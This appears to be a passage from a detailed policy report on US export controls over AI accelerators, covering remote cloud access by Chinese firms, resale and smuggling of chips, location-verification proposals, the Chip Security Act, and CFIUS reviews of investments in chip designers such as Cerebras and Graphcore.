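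The limit is small for a cloud company but still allows substantial AI training. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H800 chips to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. An H800 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 757 H100s would take about five months to do the same training. The 2.8 million hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and failed experiments.

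TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't restrict how long a customer keeps the chips. A company willing to wait can do twice as much training by renting them for twice as long, but a laboratory that takes a year to train each model will fall behind competitors that take a month. Unless BIS raises the limit, it will allow fewer chips as each generation becomes faster.

### Separating customers in a shared fleet

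Rented computing power is easy to count when a customer reserves particular chips. A reserved block of 256 Ironwood chips has about 9.4 million TPP whether it is busy or idle. But many cloud services share chips between customers. When a company sells access to a language model, the same accelerator may handle requests from dozens of customers in a fraction of a second.

Suppose such a service runs on 20,000 Ironwoods, and Chinese-owned customers account for 1% of its work on average and 3% in the busiest hour. They use the equivalent of 200 chips on average, which is below the limit, and 600 at the peak, which is almost twice the limit. One could also argue that they have access to all 20,000. BIS is unlikely to want operators to count every chip, since that would put many ordinary online services over the limit, but an operator has to choose a counting method before it can know whether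 it needs a licence. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies discuss the threshold and the pooling of sites in their comments to BIS.

The count can affect many more chips than those Chinese customers use, because the licence requirement covers items going to a data centre that will provide the access. Read literally, the rule requires a licence for every new 3A090 chip going to that data centre once restricted customers exceed the limit, including, for example, chips that will serve only a German hospital. If the operator's sites form one linked fleet, the requirement could extend to all its foreign sites.

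This is why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating restricted customers from the rest. The most thorough method is to give those customers their own data centre, with its own storage and its own software for assigning work. That site would still need a licence if it exceeded the limit, but the rest of the fleet might not. Separation is expensive because idle chips on one side can't be used when the other is busy. It would also suit TPU pods poorly, since their value comes partly from connecting thousands of chips.

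A cheaper method is to set a cap in the software that assigns work to chips, which an operator like Google controls for its own accelerators. The operator could label every job with the customer's ultimate parent and refuse any job that would bring restricted customers' combined use above 325 Ironwoods. The fleet could then stay linked. The cap depends on accurate labels, but a Chinese group might open accounts through subsidiaries in several countries or rent through a reseller that conceals its customers.

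Google will find it harder to check who uses its TPUs as other companies begin to run them. When Oracle offers TPUs from its own cloud, Oracle will know the customers and control their accounts. If Google ships the racks to an Oracle data centre abroad, it will have to ask Oracle about those customers, much as a GPU seller has to ask its buyers now.

### Google's and OpenAI's Chinese customers in Singapore

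In July 2026, Google and OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military, but the list doesn't by itself prohibit exports. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales broke no US law because the controls targeted particular entities and places, and Singapore was not restricted.

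Google said its AI products were available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. It also acknowledged that controls based only on location are easy to evade, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). OpenAI said it had cut off users linked to Alibaba the month before because it suspected distillation, and had informed the US government. It still served Chinese-owned companies in places where it could monitor them. Anthropic had barred Chinese companies and their foreign branches, but admitted the ban was hard to enforce.

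These companies bought answers from AI models rather than renting chips. The distinction is less clear for Google because it runs its own models largely on TPUs. A Tencent subsidiary that sends questions to Google's Gemini model uses TPU time, though it can't choose what program the chips run.

Whether section 744.24 covers a hosted AI model such as Gemini depends on what counts as "indirect access" to computing power. BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using large amounts of computing power to train or run advanced models. A company that uses Gemini for customer support is arguably running an advanced model on someone else's chips, but it could also be seen as arguably just buying a finished service. If BIS wanted to control every sale of AI answers, it would have reason to say so explicitly.

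Even on the broad reading, few customers would exceed the limit. If a model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and the chips reach 20% of their peak speed, 325 Ironwoods could process roughly 130 billion tokens a day. A popular consumer app might need that many, but an engineering department almost certainly wouldn't. The control would also do little to prevent distillation, because a company can learn a good deal from a set of answers that took few chips to produce.

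### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Garekar writes that it was not illegal for data centres in Southeast Asia to provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the government acted in November. Wiley reads the earlier law the same way. The rule itself gives less assurance that this was legal, and Morrison Foerster says it contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

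The dispute probably depends on how the chips reached the data centre. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing one and says a licence was already required to export advanced chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If a Malaysian cloud company bought chips for general use and later rented some to ByteDance, the Malaysian company would be the end user, and the advisory opinions would cover the rental. But if it built the data centre for ByteDance alone, with ByteDance choosing the chips and paying in advance, BIS could argue that the chips had been for ByteDance from the start. The opinions would then be a weaker defence because they dealt with computing services, not hardware purchases.

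The data centre's operator could reply that it owned the chips, controlled the building and could have found another tenant. It could also argue that BIS would hardly have needed a new control if the old one already covered remote customers. An operator that installed its own accelerators for its cloud has a particularly good case, because it had its own reasons for buying them and usually served many customers at once.

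BIS's guidance of May 2026 protected data centres that already had such chips, but only "until further notice". The February deadline may end that protection for data centres with large Chinese customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the guidance's reference to voluntary disclosure might signal more attention to enforcement. A company should take legal advice before applying for a licence to continue its service, because the application could draw attention to how it obtained the chips.

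### The case for the control and the objections

BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. Its case is strongest for training. A laboratory gets much the same model whether it owns 10,000 chips or rents them, so a rule that stops only purchases leaves renting as an obvious way around it. This matters especially for custom accelerators, because a cloud customer gets a working system, while few buyers could run a smuggled TPU without Google's racks and networking.

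The opposing argument is that rental gives the United States more control than a ban would. An American cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and can cut the customer off. If Chinese companies can't rent, they may spend more on Huawei's accelerators, which the United States can't switch off. But a cloud company can't recover a model after the customer has downloaded it, so cutting off access is of limited use once training is complete. It is more useful for inference, where the customer needs the chips every day.

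The affected countries have been cautious in public. Singapore's government said it was studying the rule, consulting companies and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with US officials. It added that it doesn't condone firms using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that tighter controls could slow this investment.

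Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market that favours American cloud companies. That is a fair description of the requirement for the five countries, but it is less accurate for remote access by Chinese companies, where American operators need the same licence as everyone else. American operators that lose their Chinese customers can still add chips in Singapore for other customers, while a local competitor has to apply for a licence whether or not it serves Chinese companies.

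Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) complains that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion. The outlet is little known, but BIS's stated reasons do lack such evidence. Garekar reports that the US aims to crack down on companies like Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre firm under investigation in the US and Singapore. One suspected company is weak support for restrictions on five countries, though BIS may have evidence that it can't publish.

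Cloud companies have until 19 January 2027 to file formal comments. Their most practical complaint will probably be that they can't tell how to measure a shared service. The rule's unusual drafting may have contributed to this confusion. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS could remove much of the doubt by stating how to count shared chips and whether buying a model's answers counts as access to computing power.

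Even if the count were clearer, the control would not cover the trained model. The same rule removed 4E091, the entry for the weights of advanced AI models, which BIS had created in the AI Diffusion Rule and never enforced. A Chinese company that trains a model on 325 rented Ironwoods, or on more under a licence, can therefore take the weights back to China without a licence under that entry.

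## Resale, second-hand transfer and smuggling

An operator that rents out a chip keeps the hardware and can end the service, but it loses that control once it sells the chip. Operators replace their accelerators every few years, and US law controls a retired chip as strictly as a new one because its TPP doesn't fall with age. Few large fleets of custom chips are old enough to be replaced yet. If operators keep their chips for five or six years, the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Epoch AI counted in one quarter of 2026 will come out of service in the early 2030s.

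### What counts as a transfer

A deal within one foreign country falls under US control if it changes the chips' end user or end use. Applied to the ways a chip can change hands after installation, that definition probably gives these results:

| Event | Is it a transfer? |
|---|---|
| Sale to another operator | Yes, even if the racks stay where they are |
| Lease in which the tenant runs the racks | Yes, because the tenant becomes the end user |
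| Pledge to a bank as loan collateral | Probably not, because the same company keeps using the chips |
| Seizure and sale by the bank | Yes, at the sale |
| Insolvency | Probably not when a liquidator takes charge, but yes when the liquidator sells |
| Sale of working boards as scrap | Yes, if the recycler or a later buyer could use them |

If the chips also leave the country, the deal is a reexport. Whether either kind of deal needs a licence depends on the destination and the new user, as with a first delivery.

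Lenders have the most reason to check resale restrictions before they sign. A bank that seizes accelerators in Singapore can't simply sell them to the highest bidder, so it should value them on the assumption that many bidders will need a licence. The same applies to a liquidator, and a Singaporean court's order to sell the assets doesn't replace permission from BIS. A bankrupt company's licence also doesn't pass automatically to whoever buys its equipment.

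Labeling a chip as scrap doesn't change its export classification. An operator that wants to sell old boards without checking every buyer can destroy the processors first.

### 5,000 retired chips in Singapore

Suppose an American operator retires 5,000 accelerators in Singapore, and a local broker offers to buy them. The chips match Google's TPU v4 from 2021, which performs 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of less than 600 square millimetres. Each chip therefore has a TPP of 4,400 and a performance density above 7.3. Its density puts it in 3A090.a even though its TPP is under the 4,800 limit.

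The operator must classify the chips because it is the company transferring them. The broker couldn't classify them without their specifications. If the broker buys the chips and later ships or resells them, it must classify them for its own deal and will need the specifications in writing.

The operator must also find out who will use the chips. It could install them in Singapore without a licence because its headquarters are in the United States, but that exclusion doesn't pass to a Singaporean buyer. A broker isn't an end user either. If it has no customer yet, BIS has little to review, so the operator should refuse to apply until the broker names one. The answer then depends on the name:

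| The broker's customer | Does the deal need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A US company's data centre in Singapore | Probably not, if the seller files the required reports |
| A Singaporean university | Yes |
| A German company, for use in Germany | Probably not, if the chips go straight there |
| A Chinese group's subsidiary in any country | Yes, and officials would presume denial |

A Singaporean cloud company would also need a licence, and BIS might have a second reason to require one under the remote-access control. The 5,000 chips total 22 million TPP, and the company would exceed that control's limit if it rented more than 2,727 of them to Chinese groups.

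The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS's guidance on warning signs obliges companies to make checks, but that the "knowledge" standard limits their liability for what buyers do later. A seller that asked sensible questions and was lied to is therefore in a much better position than one that avoided asking. With custom chips, one useful question is what software the buyer will run. A buyer that wants 5,000 accelerators but shows no interest in the compiler either doesn't understand the purchase or has undisclosed plans for the chips.

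The operator may decide the sale isn't worth the trouble. It can return the chips to the United States without a US export licence, or destroy them. Old custom chips sell for little, so destroying them will often be cheaper than applying for a licence.

In much of the world, owners can resell controlled AI chips without telling BIS. For example, a German operator needs no licence to sell them to another German company with no Chinese parent, and nobody has to report the sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that BIS require notice whenever a controlled AI chip changes owner. This would add paperwork to harmless deals, but without a similar rule, the official record of a chip's location can end with its first owner.

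### Are custom chips harder to divert?

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: obtaining the chips, getting them past customs controls, moving them out of the port, and transshipping them through other countries. Custom chips differ from other AI chips mainly in the first stage, because smugglers have far fewer places to buy them. To a customs officer, a crate of TPU boards looks much like any other crate of electronics.

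The buyer in China then has to make the chips work, perhaps without the operator's compiler. A large Chinese internet company could write its own compiler, but the effort would be hard to justify for the 5,000 chips in Singapore, which have about as much arithmetic capacity as 1,400 H100s. It might be worthwhile for 100,000 chips, but their disappearance would be hard to hide.

Loose boards without their racks and network are of little use for training a large model. But serving a small one may take just one board with a few chips, so a smuggler's customer could get some use from a broken-up system.

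The thin second-hand market for custom chips also discourages smuggling. Dealers in smuggled GPUs know what the chips are worth and can find another buyer if one drops out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press investigations that found between 70 and 100 sellers of banned Nvidia chips in China in 2024, and puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's. A dealer with Trainium boards would have no established resale price to go by.

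These barriers have fallen because TPUs now run with widely used open software and Google delivers them to other companies' sites. Outside sales probably matter more than the software, because they give complete systems, including racks, to owners who might resell them, go bankrupt or turn out to be front companies. The barriers for Trainium could also fall as Amazon expands its supply.

Every case in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions involves Nvidia chips, but this is weak evidence that custom chips are safe from diversion. The list covers 2024 and 2025, when outsiders owned hardly any TPUs, and it draws on indictments and news reports by people who were mostly looking for Nvidia hardware. An operator that lost a few hundred boards would also have little reason to announce it. Huawei's use of Sophgo shows that a chip made to order can be diverted at the foundry, before there is any finished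 product to smuggle.

### How many standard chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

The researchers estimated this number in two ways. First, they added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, though the true share could be as low as 10% or as high as 60% or 80% (the report gives both upper limits in different places). This method gave a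 median of about 530,000.

For the second method, Epoch AI started with grey-market sellers in China. It multiplied their likely number by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations to get the combined figure.

The rough agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance because both, like a third estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, depend on the same small body of reporting. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the allegations in the first method, and neither had been proved. The second method uses a market model from earlier work at CNAS, which estimated 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The ChinaTalk analyst also started from the CNAS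 figure and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since an exporter in Malaysia has to hide the shipment but selling such chips isn't illegal in China. But two countries' records of the same trade often differ for more ordinary reasons, such as different product codes or goods that pass through a third port.

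The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, a US server maker. According to Epoch AI, the Justice Department indicted several of its employees and accused them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which sent servers on to China through brokers. The indictment describes $510 million of servers reaching China in April and May 2025. These are allegations, and Epoch AI allows that only half of the $2.5 billion in hardware may have been diverted to China. Its figure of 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, a much smaller case, is firmer because a plea deal supports it.

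In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The plea deal alone makes that statement hard to defend, even if the larger totals are uncertain.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia, is the most disputed case. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia inspected the sites, it catalogued equipment containing about 86,000. The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips is based on the difference of about 50,000.

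US officials have confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed, but they have not confirmed that conclusion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened an inquiry into possible diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes its inquiry as criminal. In the statement, the departments did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

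Nvidia's account is harder to reconcile with the trade records. The company says its ban has been in place since June 2025, apart from spare parts that Commerce allowed. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. That same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Nvidia would have had little reason to ask if its ban was already in force. The chips could have come through server makers that had bought them earlier, but that would not explain why Nvidia asked.

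Nvidia also said that its checks had found everything where it should be, and later that it had inspected more warehouses. Two of the eight data-centre operators it claimed to have visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given officials a figure for its sales to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 chips too low. It isn't clear whether these are the same 50,000.

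None of this proves that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. US officials believe that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. That suspicion also doesn't establish where the chips are.

Nvidia had trouble counting chips it had sold through other companies to a customer whose buildings it didn't control. Google can count the TPUs in its own data centres far more easily, because the software that assigns work to them has to track which ones are available. Google will lose some of that advantage with each system it ships to somebody else.

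### Checking where a chip is

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed building chips that can help prove where they are. The most promising method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the exchange took.

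A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within three milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away by cable. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore rules out China, but a slow one could mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is busy.

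*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that locating a chip by the delay in its replies to a landmark server is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Satellite signals also don't reach well into data centres. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the obvious attack is to steal the chip's key and have another device near the landmark answer for it. The smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but its failure to reply would be a reason to investigate.

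The method is therefore only as reliable as the chip's identification. Labels aren't enough, because they can be copied. In testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. A key stored inside the processor is much harder to copy. It proves which chip is responding, but not where the chip is, who owns it or what it is doing.

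Remote reporting software on a server can send the owner regular records of which chips are present and how busy they are. These records can reveal a missing machine or a sudden change in use. But whoever controls the server may be able to alter or block them, so a regulator that relies on them has to trust the company it is checking.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains how he and two colleagues compared inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal delay were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. The researchers still want inspections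 as a follow-up, because somebody has to visit the site when a chip doesn't respond. Video is a poor substitute because, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a company could stage the tour or generate it with AI.

The cost looks modest for large companies. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The necessary firmware update for Nvidia's chips might cost less than $1 million.

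An operator could apply all this to its own accelerators without waiting for a law:

1. Have the packaging company record each chip's key during final testing, before the chip can go missing.
2. Use its existing data centres as landmarks for one another, with a few run by an outside auditor.
3. Check each chip whenever its server starts and at random times afterwards.
4. Compare the replies with the inventory, and send someone to look for any chip that doesn't answer.
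5. When retiring a chip, either destroy it or make continued checks a condition of the sale.

Step 1 is the difficult one for chips already in service. An accelerator without a protected key can't sign anything, and the server beside it could respond in its place. Step 5 is weak because a buyer who breaks the contract can unplug the machine. Without the outside auditor in step 2, the system would protect the operator from thieves but give BIS no independent evidence about the operator.

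Measuring signal delay also can't detect remote use, because a TPU in Singapore responds to a location check equally quickly whether it is running jobs for a local hospital or a laboratory in Beijing.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of those two would block sales of the most powerful AI chips to China for at least 18 months.

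Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that negotiators released the defence bill on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. They say the chip measures gained momentum from the Megaspeed affair, after it emerged that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The Act imposes no duty until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so operators would be unwise to count on delay.

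*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's March text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The wording in the defence bill may differ.

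As introduced, the bill covered everything in 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so it would apply even to an operator shipping its own accelerators to its own building abroad. Read literally, the March text would also cover the 5,000 retired chips in Singapore if the operator sold them after the deadline, although its engineers designed them years before the bill. The option of physical audits could solve that problem, but few buyers of old hardware will want to pay for them.

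Supporters argue that BIS has too few staff to follow chips through a dozen countries and could use even imperfect checks to decide where to look. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would hold the location data and would report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Rehman, who supports the aim but has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits may be predictable, which would give a dishonest owner time to move chips. That criticism seems right, and Commerce could address it by requiring visits at short notice.

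The chip industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so the claim of infeasibility is hard to sustain for recent Nvidia chips. The objection is stronger for custom accelerators, because each operator would have to build and test its own version, and outsiders know little about which chips have protected keys.

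The other objection is that foreign customers may not trust chips that report to an American company. China has already questioned the security of Nvidia's products, though Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. Measuring signal delay requires neither, but nervous buyers may not care about the distinction, and some could turn to Huawei. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had also condemned the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill.

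The trust objection is weak when an operator runs its own chips, because the only company that would learn their location already knows it. It becomes a real commercial concern for Google when a foreign bank buys TPUs for its own building, and chips sold this way are also the most likely to need checking.

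## Security review of investment in chip designers

A government can control a chip indirectly by deciding who may own the company that designs it. Export licences and location checks deal with chips and design files that already exist, but a foreign investor can gain influence over a chip years earlier by buying part of its designer. The investor may then see unfinished designs, steer the company towards certain customers or move its engineers abroad.

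Security review of foreign investment matters more for start-ups and the design partners that operators rely on than for Google or Amazon, which hardly any foreign buyer could take over. In 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the US chip designer Qualcomm. Broadcom, Google's design partner, has since become a US company.

### How a CFIUS review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of nine senior officials, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that reviews foreign investment for security risks. It can examine any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). No fixed ownership percentage defines control, so the committee uses the facts of each deal to decide whether it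 could give the investor control.

CFIUS can also review a minority stake if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Critical technology includes many items on the export control list, so a chip in 3A090 and its design files almost certainly count. As Latham & Watkins (2025) and Cooley's *CFIUS Overview* explain, the investor must also gain at least one of these rights:

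- access to important technical information that isn't public, such as a chip's layout;
- a role on the board;
- involvement in substantive decisions about the critical technology.

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", which largely prevents CFIUS from reopening the deal. If they don't file, the committee can review the deal even years after completion.

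Companies must file at least 30 days before completing a deal in two situations, according to Ligelis, Fargo and colleagues (2026), in *Investing In... 2026*. The first is when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor and the investor is buying a substantial interest in a sensitive business. In the second, a designer of critical technology generally has to file if it would need a licence to export that technology to the investor. Because the second situation depends on export law, the November 2026 rule has probably widened mandatory filing as well. A Singaporean fund that wants a board seat at a Californian designer of 3A090.a chips now probably has to file, while a private French fund might not.

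The committee's own website sets out the stages:

1. The companies can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days. It may clear the deal or ask for a full notice.
2. A full notice starts a 45-day review, but only once Treasury staff accept it as complete. The companies have three business days to answer each question.
3. If concerns remain, CFIUS can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
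4. CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

A full notice can therefore take up to 120 days. It can take longer in practice, because companies that run out of time often withdraw the notice and file again.

CFIUS can clear a deal outright or attach conditions, such as keeping the investor away from design files. If conditions aren't enough, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. In 2025 the committee received 207 full notices and imposed conditions on 25. Companies abandoned seven deals because they couldn't resolve the committee's concerns or wouldn't accept its terms. Presidents have formally blocked only 11 deals since 1990, and four of those involved semiconductor companies.

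### Cerebras and G42

Cerebras, the US company that makes wafer-sized accelerators, filed to go public in September 2024. It disclosed that the Abu Dhabi group G42 provided more than 80% of its revenue and planned to buy more than 22 million of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The companies had voluntarily notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).

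G42 had agreed to pay $335 million by April 2025 for a stake of just over 5% in Cerebras. *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (Edwards, 2024) cited a Reuters report that the security review of this investment would probably delay Cerebras's public offering, planned for mid-October. Members of Congress had worried about G42's connections to China, although G42 had by then reduced its investments there, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami.

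The companies then changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and argued that the deal no longer needed a CFIUS review. Giving up votes makes it harder to claim that an investor controls a company, but voting isn't one of the three rights that bring a minority stake under review. CFIUS could still have had jurisdiction if G42's shares gave it access to unpublished designs.

On 31 March 2025 Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* instead attributed the outcome to the switch to non-voting shares, which Cerebras believed made clearance unnecessary. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it accepted that argument or imposed conditions.

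The review delayed Cerebras's public offering by about five and a half months, but it doesn't explain why the company still hadn't gone public six months after the clearance. Renaissance Capital (2025) reported that Cerebras withdrew the offering on 3 October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion. That was more than the estimated $800 million the public offering would have raised, so Cerebras had less need of it by then.

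Cerebras filed again in 2026. Its revenue had grown from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510.0 million in 2025, according to Quartr's *Registration filing*, a summary of the new prospectus. G42's share of revenue fell from 85% to 24%, according to passages quoted by PolicyRisk, but another Abu Dhabi customer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provided 62% in 2025. Together they provided 86%, or about $439 million, so Cerebras depended on Abu Dhabi as heavily as before. CFIUS reviews investors, so it cannot review a foreign customer that buys no shares, although that customer's orders may need export licences.

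Cerebras' largest new customer is OpenAI, an American company. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) describes a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras' 2025 revenue. On 4 May 2026 Cerebras offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, which would raise at least $3.2 billion. One class of shares would carry about 99.2% of the votes after the offering, so small investors' votes may have little effect.

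### Rain AI and Graphcore

In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round for Rain AI. Rain was a Californian start-up, partly financed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that designed chips inspired by the brain. CFIUS told Prosperity7 to undo the investment, and the fund sold its shares to a Silicon Valley firm, Grep VC, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023).

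The data firm PitchBook recorded the sale, but the claim that CFIUS forced it comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The case isn't among the 11 presidential blocks, so if the account is right, the committee forced the sale without a formal order. The number of presidential blocks would then understate the committee's influence.

The Rain and Cerebras cases don't establish that CFIUS treated Saudi money more harshly than Emirati money, because they differ in other ways. Rain's Saudi backer was a lead investor in a young company, a position that often brings a board seat and close contact with the engineers, whereas G42 accepted nonvoting shares in Cerebras. The Biden administration handled Rain, and the Trump administration cleared Cerebras while it was seeking closer ties with the UAE. Without the committee's reasons, outsiders can't tell which difference mattered most.

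Britain's equivalent law is the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A buyer generally has to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI and computing hardware. Such a deal is legally void if completed without approval. The government has 30 working days for a first review and can extend that to examine the deal more closely. Like CFIUS, it can clear a deal, impose conditions or block it.

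The Act applied to Graphcore, an AI chip designer in Bristol that the Japanese group SoftBank bought in July 2024. The press first reported the talks in February, and some people close to the deal had feared that the Act would delay it (UKTN, 2024). Graphcore's chief executive said the purchase closed after the UK government gave national security clearance and regulators in Britain and the US approved it (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The companies haven't said how much of those five months the review took.

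Graphcore badly needed a buyer. Investors had valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it had sales of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million, according to Alliance News' *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. Blocking the sale might have kept the company British for only a short time, because its engineers could have left if it ran out of money. SoftBank was also an easy buyer to approve because it is based in an allied country and already owned about 90% of Arm, Britain's best-known chip designer.

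### American money in Chinese chip designers

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States. Since 2 January 2025, a separate Treasury programme has restricted American investment in Chinese companies, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, that work on chips, quantum computing or AI.

For chip designers, the programme uses the same limits as the export rules. An American fund can't invest in a private Shanghai start-up that designs an accelerator fast enough to fall under 3A090.a. If the start-up designs only slower chips, the fund may invest but has to notify the US Treasury, unless the start-up is on the Entity List, as Sophgo is, in which case the fund can't invest. A single covered chip project is enough for these rules to apply, because Treasury refused to exempt companies for which such work is a small part of the business.

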